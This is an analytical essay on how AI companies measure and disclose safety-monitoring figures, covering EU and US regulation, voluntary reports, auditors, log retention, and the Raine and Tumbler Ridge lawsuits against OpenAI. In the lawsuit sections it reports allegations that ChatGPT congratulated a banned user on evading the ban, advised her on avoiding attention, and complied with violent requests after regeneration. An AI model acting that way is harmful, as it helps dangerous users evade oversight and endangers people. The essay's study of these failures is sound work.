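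Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has also banned certain systems that can generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system not intended for this purpose is banned if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. The regulation sets no minimum recall or maximum correction time, but a provider defending its safeguards would presumably want to show how many such requests its filter catches and how quickly it fixes the misses.

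act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the EU code requires providers of the most capable models to track and document relevant information about serious incidents and report it without undue delay. These reports can include data on near misses from the provider's own monitoring, which is the closest the code comes to a filter metric. Providers also submit a safety report to the EU's AI Office before release, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. They have to publish summaries only when doing so is necessary to reduce risk, so the public sees much less of this information.

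In California, a large developer's duty to monitor depends on what it promises. It must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework says the developer will test its filter's recall every month, skipping a month could break the law. A framework that promises only "appropriate monitoring" is much harder to violate. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties against large developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties discourage false numbers, but they also give cautious lawyers a reason to keep numbers out of the framework.

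Outsiders can at least check whether a company has published a required document. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The group could not have made the same complaint about a late or empty summary of risks from internal use, because those summaries are confidential.

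Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests in both states. Instead, the authorities will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries once a year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first one, and New York's follows in 2028. If a summary listed three incidents among five developers, a reader would not know whether one company had all three or how heavily the public used each company's models, and so could infer little about any company's safety from the count.

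### Does the Digital Services Act reach chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes much closer to requiring these figures. It governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Article 15 requires platforms above a minimum size to publish, at least once a year, indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. They must also publish how many complaints they received about their decisions, the median time they took to resolve those complaints, and how many decisions they reversed. Once the Commission designates them, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, break down accuracy by language, and undergo an independent audit every year.

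The breakdown by language is particularly useful for finding errors concentrated in one group. But Article 15 doesn't define the error rate. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, users complain about 500 of the removals, and the platform restores 300. The platform could report an error rate of 3 percent (300 of 10,000) or 60 percent (300 of 500). Neither is the false positive rate, which can't be calculated without the number of acceptable posts. The median handling time is also open to interpretation. OpenAI, for example, published unweighted medians of medians in its report under the Act.

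That report also shows that the Act already applies to ChatGPT in some respects, but how far it applies is harder to determine. The Act was written for search engines and for services that store or spread what users post, and a private conversation with a chatbot fits neither description well. A chatbot's web search, or a page where users share what they made with it, is a better fit. A chatbot can also be part of a larger service that the Commission has designated, as Grok is on the social network X. The July 2026 regulation makes the AI Office responsible under the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are built into, a designated platform or search engine.

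Even where the Act applies, it may not require the most relevant figures. It defines content moderation as action against material that *users* provide, which arguably excludes filtering a model's own answer or using a fallback to replace it with another model's. A chatbot company could report fully on posts in its sharing gallery while publishing nothing about how often it blocks ordinary questions.

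### What companies publish voluntarily

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more than these laws require. The main weakness of their figures is that most lack the denominator or breakdown needed to calculate a useful rate.

| Published figure | What is missing | What a reader therefore can't calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 | The number of active accounts, and bans by reason | The share of accounts banned for misuse |
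| Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans | The number of appeals decided, and an audit of bans that nobody appealed | The share of appeals that succeeded once decided, and the share of bans that were wrong |
| Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions | Sessions and triggers by subject, and the share of triggers that were correct | The rate for biologists or security engineers, and the false positive rate |
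| Fable 5.1 has about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code | The rate before or after | How many interventions remain |
| OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 | The number of cases flagged and reviewed | The share of dangerous-looking cases that led to a referral |

Anthropic's reports on bans lack an audit that would let outsiders estimate how many bans were wrong. About 11 million of the bans drew no appeal. If 0.1 percent of those were wrong, they would add 11,000 mistakes to the 42,000 that Anthropic corrected, and about 0.5 percent of all bans would have been wrong. If 2 percent were wrong, they would add 220,000 mistakes and raise the share of wrong bans to about 2.3 percent. Everything Anthropic published is consistent with both cases. A review of 1,000 randomly chosen bans without an appeal would distinguish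 them, because reviewers would expect to find about one mistake in the first case and twenty in the second.

Business customers can more easily check fallback rates. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) describes the safeguards as a control that companies depend on but don't operate, since Anthropic sets their scope and sensitivity. A customer can still count the fallbacks in its own logs. The customer's rate may differ from Anthropic's average without contradicting it, and is a better guide to what its own staff will experience.

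### Who can check the figures?

Rao and colleagues report doubts raised at the NIST workshops about whether a company's monitoring of its own compliance should be trusted. These doubts are reasonable even if nobody lies, because the company chooses the definition of a violation, the sample, the reviewers and the figures it releases, and each choice can make its compliance look better than it is.

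Anyone with access to the logs can check some claims easily. Suppose a company reports that 90 percent of its flags are correct. An outside assessor draws 200 flags at random, has independent reviewers label them, and finds that 160 are correct. The 95 percent interval for precision runs from about 74 to 85 percent, so the company's figure is almost certainly too high under those reviewers' definition of a violation. Recall is much harder to check because the assessor has to search unflagged traffic for missed violations.

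An assessor also needs to check that the log is complete. They can do this by sending marked test messages through the public product and looking for them in the log. If all 1,000 messages appear, the assessor can use the rule of three to estimate that the log misses at most about 0.3 percent of similar traffic. This test can't detect gaps in routes the assessor didn't use, such as an unmonitored programming interface.

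Until recently, outsiders rarely had this kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The kind of access is similar, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Six people can question staff and audit samples but can't continuously check a service of this size, so what they choose to examine matters a great deal.

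OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Scope matters because readers may take an assessor's silence about a filter as approval, even when the assessor was never asked to examine it. Delays also matter more for operational metrics than for most research. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter about two months after launch, so a report on the original filter published three months late would have described something users no longer encountered. METR now works with both companies, which may help it notice when they use the same word for different quantities, but a mistake in its methods could also affect both.

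A third kind of check comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

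An audit of internal controls may also leave the published figures unchecked. An auditor might confirm that a company has a procedure for measuring its filter's false positive rate and that employees follow it, without relabelling any messages to test the rate itself. Such an audit would still be useful because it could expose a company that never measured the rate.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the July 2026 regulation, it supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as with ChatGPT and Claude. It can order a company to give it access to a system, explain the system, and keep data and documents. It can also inspect the company's premises in the EU and appoint outside auditors. If a company refuses an order, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover. The Office must publish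 its decisions on non-compliance.

No private assessor has powers comparable to the AI Office's. However, the Office can use its powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't require companies to publish accurate filter metrics. An inspector could obtain a company's recall figures while investigating whether its safeguards against abuse images were adequate, but couldn't open a case just because an advertised fallback rate looked too low.

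### How long should companies keep the logs?

Messages can be relabeled only if they have been kept. Many business customers had negotiated *zero data retention*, under which an AI company doesn't store their prompts or the answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 (Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for vetted users), it required all traffic to both to be stored for 30 days. Forrester explains that this requirement overrode existing agreements, applied on other companies' platforms as well as Anthropic's own, and allowed no opt-out. Consumer subscriptions already had a retention period.

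Anthropic wanted the data to detect new attacks, catch misuse spread over several requests and reduce false positives, all of which require reading past traffic. It said it would not train models on the data, would log every instance of human access, and would delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester also links the 30-day retention period to a White House order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggests that safety monitoring and government visibility are now "adjacent concepts". The link seems weak, because giving officials early access to a model doesn't give them customers' prompts. But a law firm or hospital still has good reason to worry about any new store of confidential text, regardless of who might request it.

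A 30-day retention period is long enough to investigate a campaign that someone notices within a week, but too short for many other purposes. An auditor who arrives at the end of a 90-day quarter can sample only the last third of the quarter's traffic. A company that discovers an incident 40 days after it happened can still meet California's 15-day reporting deadline, but the conversation that caused the incident may already have been deleted. According to act legal, the European Commission is concerned that information from the lead-up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten before a provider knows that anything has happened.

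The EU code's retention periods don't solve this problem because they apply to the company's paperwork, not to users' messages. Signatories must keep incident reports for at least five years and detailed records of their risk management for at least ten, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

If a company deletes the text of messages but stores each filter decision, score and version number, anyone with access can recalculate last year's trigger rate. Rechecking the filter's precision requires the text. Keeping a small random sample of messages for longer would make that possible with much less loss of privacy than keeping them all, though the loss would fall entirely on the people in the sample. Outside verification would reduce their privacy further, since every independent reviewer is another stranger reading private conversations.

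In September 2026, Anthropic offered business customers an alternative. According to Axios, the company claimed that its new safeguards could protect customers as well as zero data retention does while still letting it police malicious use. If so, businesses would no longer have to choose between using Anthropic's best models and keeping their confidentiality promises. Verifying Anthropic's figures would depend largely on whether an auditor could still read a sample of the flagged messages. A system that checked traffic automatically and kept only a count would protect customers well, but outsiders would have to take the count on trust.

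### Models that run where nobody is counting

Some developers release *open-weight* models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 3, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer receives no traffic from downloaded copies, so it has no trigger rate, review queue or accounts to ban for them. It can supply a filter such as Llama-Guard-3 with the model, but users can leave the filter off or retrain the model to stop refusing.

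Laws that require developers to report the incidents they discover work poorly for open-weight models. California's SB 53 counts releasing a model for others to copy or modify as deployment, so the developer of a large enough open-weight model must still publish a report at release. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, but may never learn of them. California and New York both let members of the public report incidents too, so a victim or researcher can report one that the developer can't see. The developer of a smaller open-weight model, below the computing threshold, has no duty to report incidents under either law.

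Comparing companies by the misuse they report is misleading when some of them can't observe how their models are used. Suppose one company reports 10,000 attempts to get malware from its hosted chatbot, while another, which only distributes model weights, reports none. The second company reports none because it can't observe any attempts, and attackers may prefer its model.

Even a hosted service's own misuse trend can mislead, because people can move to models the company doesn't monitor. If 1,000 people a month tried to misuse a chatbot and a stricter filter drove 400 of them to a downloaded model, the company would see attempts fall by 40 percent. It might credit its safeguards, although just as many people would still be trying to do harm.

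Companies that host open-weight models can log traffic and run filters, so part of this use is measurable in principle. They would have to agree on what to count, and their figures would still leave out anyone running a model at home. The available evidence about home use comes from police investigations, malware found on victims' computers and reports from people who were harmed.

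## Can monitoring figures show that a company exercised due diligence?

Whether a company's monitoring records show due diligence depends partly on how the term is defined, because negligence law, international guidance and some recent state laws set different tests. In a lawsuit over harm that followed chatbot use, the injured person's lawyers search the company's logs for warnings it ignored, and the company's lawyers look for evidence that its safeguards worked.

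### What counts as due diligence

Both disputes described below include claims of negligence. To win such a claim in an American court, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury. Reasonable care means what a careful company would have done in the circumstances, given what it knew or should have known at the time. A company therefore isn't necessarily negligent if its filter misses a dangerous message.

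Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known version of the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but the formula shows which figures would be useful. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and a second review of each would cost $50, or $500,000 in total. If the reviews would lower the yearly chance of a $100 million disaster by one percentage point, they would prevent $1 million of expected harm, so skipping them looks careless. A reduction of a tenth of a point would prevent only $100,000, which is less than the reviews cost. The result depends on how much the reviews would reduce the chance of disaster, which trigger rates and review latencies don't measure.

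Common practice in an industry is relevant to whether a company took reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them. A chatbot company therefore can't prove that it took reasonable care just by showing that its filter's recall matches its competitors'.

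The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe due diligence as a continuing process in which a company assesses how its business might harm people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether its actions are working, and communicates how it is addressing the harm. The principles call for tracking with suitable qualitative and quantitative indicators and feedback from the people affected. In 2018 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, set out a similar six-step process that includes remedies for people a company has already harmed. Its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) applies this approach to companies that supply, develop or use AI systems.

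A company that measures its filter's misses every month, notices a rise and retrains the filter is exercising due diligence as the UN and OECD describe it, even if somebody is later hurt. But their guidance isn't legally binding on companies, and the UN's commentary warns that due diligence won't automatically free a company from liability. Conversely, a company with no monitoring can defeat a negligence claim if monitoring would not have prevented the injury.

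Some state laws reward companies for following a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a few practices, such as deploying an AI system with intent to encourage suicide or violence. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through user feedback or adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

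Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, covered discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It presumed that companies had used reasonable care if they met its requirements, unless the attorney general showed otherwise. It also gave a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's risk management framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025 before its main duties took effect, so it is more useful as an example of how to write such a rule than as evidence of how courts would apply it.

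These defences would do little for OpenAI in the cases below, because they apply when a state attorney general enforces those particular statutes, and the families are suing under other laws in California. Still, the Texas defence gives companies a sensible reason to monitor their systems, because it helps those that find their own violations.

### What the figures can prove

A claim that a company took due care usually combines several smaller claims, and monitoring figures support some of them much better than others.

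| Claim | What monitoring figures can contribute | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard ran | Trigger counts, coverage, records of the filter's version | Proof that it covered this user and this part of the product at the time |
| The company knew of a danger | Flags, scores, repeated triggers on one account | Who saw the flags, when, and what they understood |
| The company responded | Review latency, bans, referrals | The full history of the case, including decisions not to act |
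| The safeguard worked | Recall, harmful answers that followed a refusal | A comparison with what would have happened without it |
| The care was sufficient | Estimates of remaining harm, false positives and cost | Alternatives available at the time, expert opinion, and a legal standard |

The easiest thing for a company to prove is that a safeguard ran, but a count of 50,000 blocked messages a day proves only that its filter ran on some of its traffic. The harmed person's messages may have gone through an interface that the filter didn't cover, or through an older version of the filter.

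Knowledge is harder to prove because a flag in a database is different from an employee's understanding that someone is in danger. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. They have much less often had to decide whether an automated score that nobody read also counts.

The significance of a flag also depends on how many accounts are flagged. Suppose a filter flags 100,000 accounts in a month for violent content, and ten of their owners go on to attack someone. The chance that any one flagged owner is an attacker is one in 10,000, and acting on the flags alone would mean reporting 99,990 people to the police who would not attack anyone. If reviewers narrow the accounts down to 100, including five of the ten attackers, the chance rises to one in twenty. A court could reasonably expect more of a company that has reached the shorter list.

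An average is weak evidence of how a company responded to one person. Even if staff review 99 percent of urgent flags within an hour, the plaintiff's flag may have been in the other 1 percent. A company with a long backlog may still have handled the plaintiff's case promptly. A record of who made each decision in the case, and when, is more useful.

Detecting a danger prevents harm only if it leads to action. To show that a safeguard reduced harm, a company needs to compare what happened with what would have happened without the safeguard. A randomised trial would give the clearest answer, but few people would accept switching off crisis safeguards for a random group of users. Companies can instead compare similar users before and after a change, or release the change in stages, although other changes over the same period may distort the result.

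Judging whether a company took enough care partly means judging how much danger is acceptable. A recall of 95 percent may be excellent if no known method does better, but accepting it may be careless if an inexpensive change would have raised it to 99 percent. A court would need evidence about what else the company could have done, what that would have cost, and what the company knew when it made its decision.

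### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in San Francisco. Their complaint includes unusually detailed monitoring figures, which are the parents' allegations. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint at length.

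The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's own systems "tracked but never stopped". Adam Raine's parents allege that these systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. They allege that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. They also say that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, and that the conversations continued even after the system recognised signs of injury in photographs he uploaded.

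The confidence scores are strong evidence of danger if they are accurate probabilities. In that case, at least 90 percent of the 23 highest-scoring messages and half of the other 158 above 50 percent would really concern self-harm, about 100 in total. But many classifiers' scores are not accurate probabilities, so messages scored at 90 percent can be wrongly flagged much more than a tenth of the time. To interpret the scores, the court would need OpenAI's measurements of how often messages in each range really concerned self-harm.

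Adam's weekly flags rose, but the share of his messages that triggered a flag may have hardly changed. According to the amended complaint, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "a few dozen" means 36, his use grew about eightfold, while his weekly flags grew seven- to tenfold between December and April. A dashboard that tracked flags per message could therefore have missed his decline, while a count of flags per user would have shown it clearly. For a teenager's safety, the count is the better measure, because twenty messages about self-harm in a week are just as worrying if he also sends a thousand about homework.

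These figures would prove that OpenAI had a warning only if its systems produced the scores at the time. The parents allege that the tracking happened in real time. Scores calculated later would show what OpenAI's technology could have detected, which is relevant to what OpenAI should have known but doesn't prove what it did know. The flags may also not have reached anyone responsible for acting on them, as in the period the Khaleej Times described, when OpenAI's investigators were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm.

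The parents also say that OpenAI's moderation system gave a photograph Adam uploaded on the day he died a score of 0 percent for self-harm risk, even though his earlier conversations made its meaning clear. If so, the system checked the photograph but failed to detect the risk. Both sides could use the score as evidence. The parents can argue that a system with months of context should not have judged the picture in isolation, while OpenAI could argue that it received no automated alarm at the decisive moment.

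The amended complaint also gives a possible reason why the flags had so little effect. The parents allege that in May 2024 OpenAI stopped instructing the model to refuse conversations about self-harm and instead instructed it to stay in them and let users feel heard. They say that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instructed the model to take extra care instead. Some clinicians might consider a supportive conversation safer than a flat refusal, so the change is not obviously careless. To judge whether it was, a court would need OpenAI's reasons, the advice it received and the tests it ran. The number of flags wouldn't be enough, because a filter can correctly detect a crisis even when the model has been instructed to keep talking.

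OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it, and that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI is therefore relying on the same conversations as his parents.

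### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT.

OpenAI describes the case most clearly in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026). An automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police, because the reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

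After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its system for spotting banned users who returned had not caught her. Reports of the court filings differ on when the second account began. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that she created it after the ban, on the same device. Claims Journal's *ChatGPT Told Alleged Canada Mass Shooter She'd Be 'Worshipped'* (2026) reports that she opened it in March 2024 and returned to it about two days after the ban.

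When she opened the account could be important in judging OpenAI's care. If she opened it after the ban, a check on new sign-ups from her device might have caught it. If it was already more than a year old, a system that looked only for new accounts could have missed it, and OpenAI would have needed to search for her existing accounts when it imposed the ban. A count of banned accounts would record the June ban as completed but would not show when she opened the other account.

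O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since adopted the more flexible referral criteria described earlier, and would have referred the account to the police under them. The company also promised to improve its detection of repeat offenders, give the Canadian police a direct contact, and periodically check the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

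#### What the plaintiffs allege

Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued on 2 September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The province of British Columbia sued on 21 September. All these cases are in federal court in San Francisco.

British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. The September lawsuits attribute the decision to the company's global affairs team, but OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Dupré, 2026) cites earlier *Wall Street Journal* reporting that some employees had wanted to tell the police.

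If the plaintiffs can prove this, it would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than any number of flags, because it would show that people read the conversations, recognised a danger and proposed a specific response. But disagreement doesn't prove that the final decision was careless, since a careful process should allow for it. The reviewers' notes would be more useful, especially if they recorded what each person had read, which criteria they applied and why the recommendation wasn't adopted.

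Court filings unsealed on 8 December 2026 contain many more allegations about the period after the ban. According to NPR, the plaintiffs claim that the user asked more than 100 questions about explosives and about modifying her guns and magazines, and that ChatGPT treated them as routine. They also allege that ChatGPT congratulated her on evading the ban and advised her on how to avoid attention. If that is accurate, the conversation contained evidence that a banned user had returned, and OpenAI could have searched for that evidence without linking the two accounts by device.

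#### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. In September it argued that they should be heard in Canada. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reported in November that the company wanted the First Amendment to protect conversations with AI as it protects books and video games. NPR reports that the motion to dismiss that OpenAI filed in the week of 7 December also relied on users' right to receive information and ideas.

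The December motion includes monitoring figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT refused the user's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also said that she complained about ChatGPT's newer updates in autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent. The company accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively.

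These figures could be irrelevant to part of the case if the judge accepts OpenAI's argument that it has no duty to warn. American law generally doesn't require people to protect others from a third person's violence unless they have a special relationship with either the violent person or the potential victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court found such a relationship between a psychotherapist and a patient who had threatened to kill a particular woman. Without a comparable duty, a claim based only on OpenAI's failure to call the police would fail regardless of how well the company had monitored the account.

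The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, which generally requires proof that a defendant knowingly gave substantial help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their services and failing to remove the group. A company's estimate of how many users discuss violence would similarly show only general awareness. A record that employees had reviewed a particular person's account is more specific, but it still wouldn't prove that they meant to help that person.

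The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference. According to NPR, the police had already visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. The plaintiffs argue that officers who knew this history might have recognised the need to intervene if they had received a referral. Evidence of what the officers would have done would have to come from police files and the officers themselves, not from OpenAI's logs. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that, in its September motion, the company argued that much of the evidence about causation was in British Columbia and beyond a California court's power to demand.

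### How the same logs help both sides

Most of the disputed records can support either side, and some of the evidence needed to decide between them is not in the headline counts.

| Record | Argument against OpenAI | Argument for OpenAI | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 377 flagged messages (Raine, alleged) | Its systems detected the danger | A flag is an uncertain score, and no person may have seen it | Live timestamps and a list of who had access |
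| More than 100 directions to seek help (Raine, OpenAI's count) | ChatGPT recognised a crisis and kept talking | ChatGPT repeatedly pointed him to people who could help | What ChatGPT wrote immediately before and after each one |
| The June 2025 ban (Tumbler Ridge) | Employees saw the conversations and told nobody outside | The company detected the account, reviewed it and enforced its rules | The reviewers' notes and the criteria in force |
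| More than 1,800 refusals (Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's count) | The system had more than 1,800 signs that something was wrong | The safeguard worked more than 1,800 times | The answer that followed each refusal |
| A fall of more than 90 percent in use (Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's count) | She may have taken her plans to another service | Newer safeguards made ChatGPT less useful to her | Her activity elsewhere and what she still obtained from ChatGPT |

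The refusals show how a large count can mislead. Claims Journal quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that ChatGPT would refuse to continue a violent story, the user would click the "regenerate" icon, and ChatGPT would then comply. Suppose the user always retried until ChatGPT complied, and each attempt had the same independent chance of refusal. If that chance was 99 percent, 1,800 refusals would accompany about 18 harmful answers. At 90 percent, there would be about 200 harmful answers, and at 50 percent, about 1,800.

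The same number of refusals could therefore come from a filter or model that blocked almost every prohibited request or from one that let half of them through. A persistent user also makes the count look more impressive, because each failed attempt adds another refusal. OpenAI could resolve much of this ambiguity by publishing the share of refused requests for which the user later obtained the content. A court might also want to know how serious the successful requests were, since one answer about weapons could matter more than 50 violent stories.

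The refusals also bear on what OpenAI knew. If they were spread evenly over the 14 months before the attack, ChatGPT refused this user about four times a day. A company that uses refusals as evidence of a working safeguard can be asked why so many on one account did not lead to another human review. OpenAI might have a good answer, since a refused request for an explicit horror story does not mean the user is dangerous, and many novelists presumably get refusals too. Comparing this account with others that had 1,800 refusals would show how unusual it was.

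A similar problem affects the directions to seek help. In the Raine case, OpenAI counted more than 100 of them, or roughly one for every four flagged messages, but the totals don't show whether they came at the right times. ChatGPT might have recommended a crisis line after each of the 23 messages with the highest scores, or mostly after milder ones. Even a well-timed recommendation could do little if the next paragraph contained harmful advice. A simple count would also record as a success an exchange alleged by the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge filings, in which ChatGPT first encouraged the user to seek treatment and then, when she said that she hated hospitals, told her to forget them for now and stay with it.

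The plaintiffs can quote the worst answers from a very large record, and OpenAI can quote the totals that make its product look careful. One remedy for this selective quotation is to have independent reviewers label a random sample of each user's conversations, using rules that both sides accept beforehand. A sample could easily miss rare but serious events, such as instructions for making a weapon, so the reviewers would need to search the whole record for those.

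### Does monitoring make a company easier to sue?

OpenAI's defence in another case suggests why a company might prefer to know less. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned. OpenAI would find that argument much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where employees had reviewed the account. Its monitoring gave it a chance to prevent that attack, but also produced some of the plaintiffs' best evidence.

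The records can also become public. OpenAI and the other defendants asked Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley to keep the user's conversations sealed, citing a police investigation and American and Canadian privacy laws. Bot Mutiny reports that on 3 December 2026 she found none of their reasons sufficient and allowed only narrow redactions. The complete logs remain subject to a further decision.

Internet law provides a precedent for the worry that monitoring can increase a company's legal risk. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them. A few years earlier, another court had reached the opposite result for a service that did not review the material it carried. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims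 over their users' content and over good-faith decisions to remove it. It is much less clear that this protection extends to text generated by a company's own model.

Monitoring can raise a company's expected legal costs even when it prevents harm. Suppose a company that does no monitoring has ten serious incidents a year, and each has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $10 million judgment. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If monitoring would prevent four of those incidents but raise the chance of a judgment over each of the other six to 25 percent, the expected cost would rise to $15 million, not including the cost of the monitoring itself.

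The law can reverse that incentive by making it risky not to monitor. If courts held the company that doesn't monitor liable for 20 percent of its incidents, its expected cost would be $20 million, and monitoring would become the cheaper choice. Negligence law can already do this, because liability depends on what a company should have known as well as what it did know. After OpenAI published its estimates of suicidal planning among users in October 2025, any large chatbot company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such conversations on its own service.

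Corporate law also gives directors a reason to monitor serious problems. In *Caremark* (1996) and later cases, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, held that directors can breach their duties by making no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such problems, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of an ice cream company whose contaminated products had killed three people. The plaintiff alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. These claims are difficult to win, and they protect the company and its shareholders, so they would not directly compensate a chatbot's users. But directors still risk liability if they deliberately avoid learning about serious problems with a main product that millions of people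 use.

Deleting the evidence is also risky, because American courts expect a company to preserve relevant records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If the company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal judge can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side's case. If it destroyed them to keep them from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to the company.

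It is still reasonable to worry that legal risk will discourage companies from monitoring for dangers that are new or hard to detect. A court is less likely to decide that a company should have looked for a harm nobody had described, so the company that looks first takes on most of the legal risk. Lawyers may also advise employees to discuss difficult cases by telephone and write little down. Reviewers would then lose the notes they need to learn from mistakes, but the count of completed reviews would not change.

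Medicine has a partial solution to this problem. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals share certain analyses of errors with specialist organisations without disclosing them to most plaintiffs, who can still obtain ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI companies could protect a frank study of why a filter failed while still giving courts access to the conversation, the flag and the decision. The rule would need narrow limits, or companies could hide embarrassing facts by putting them in a protected report.

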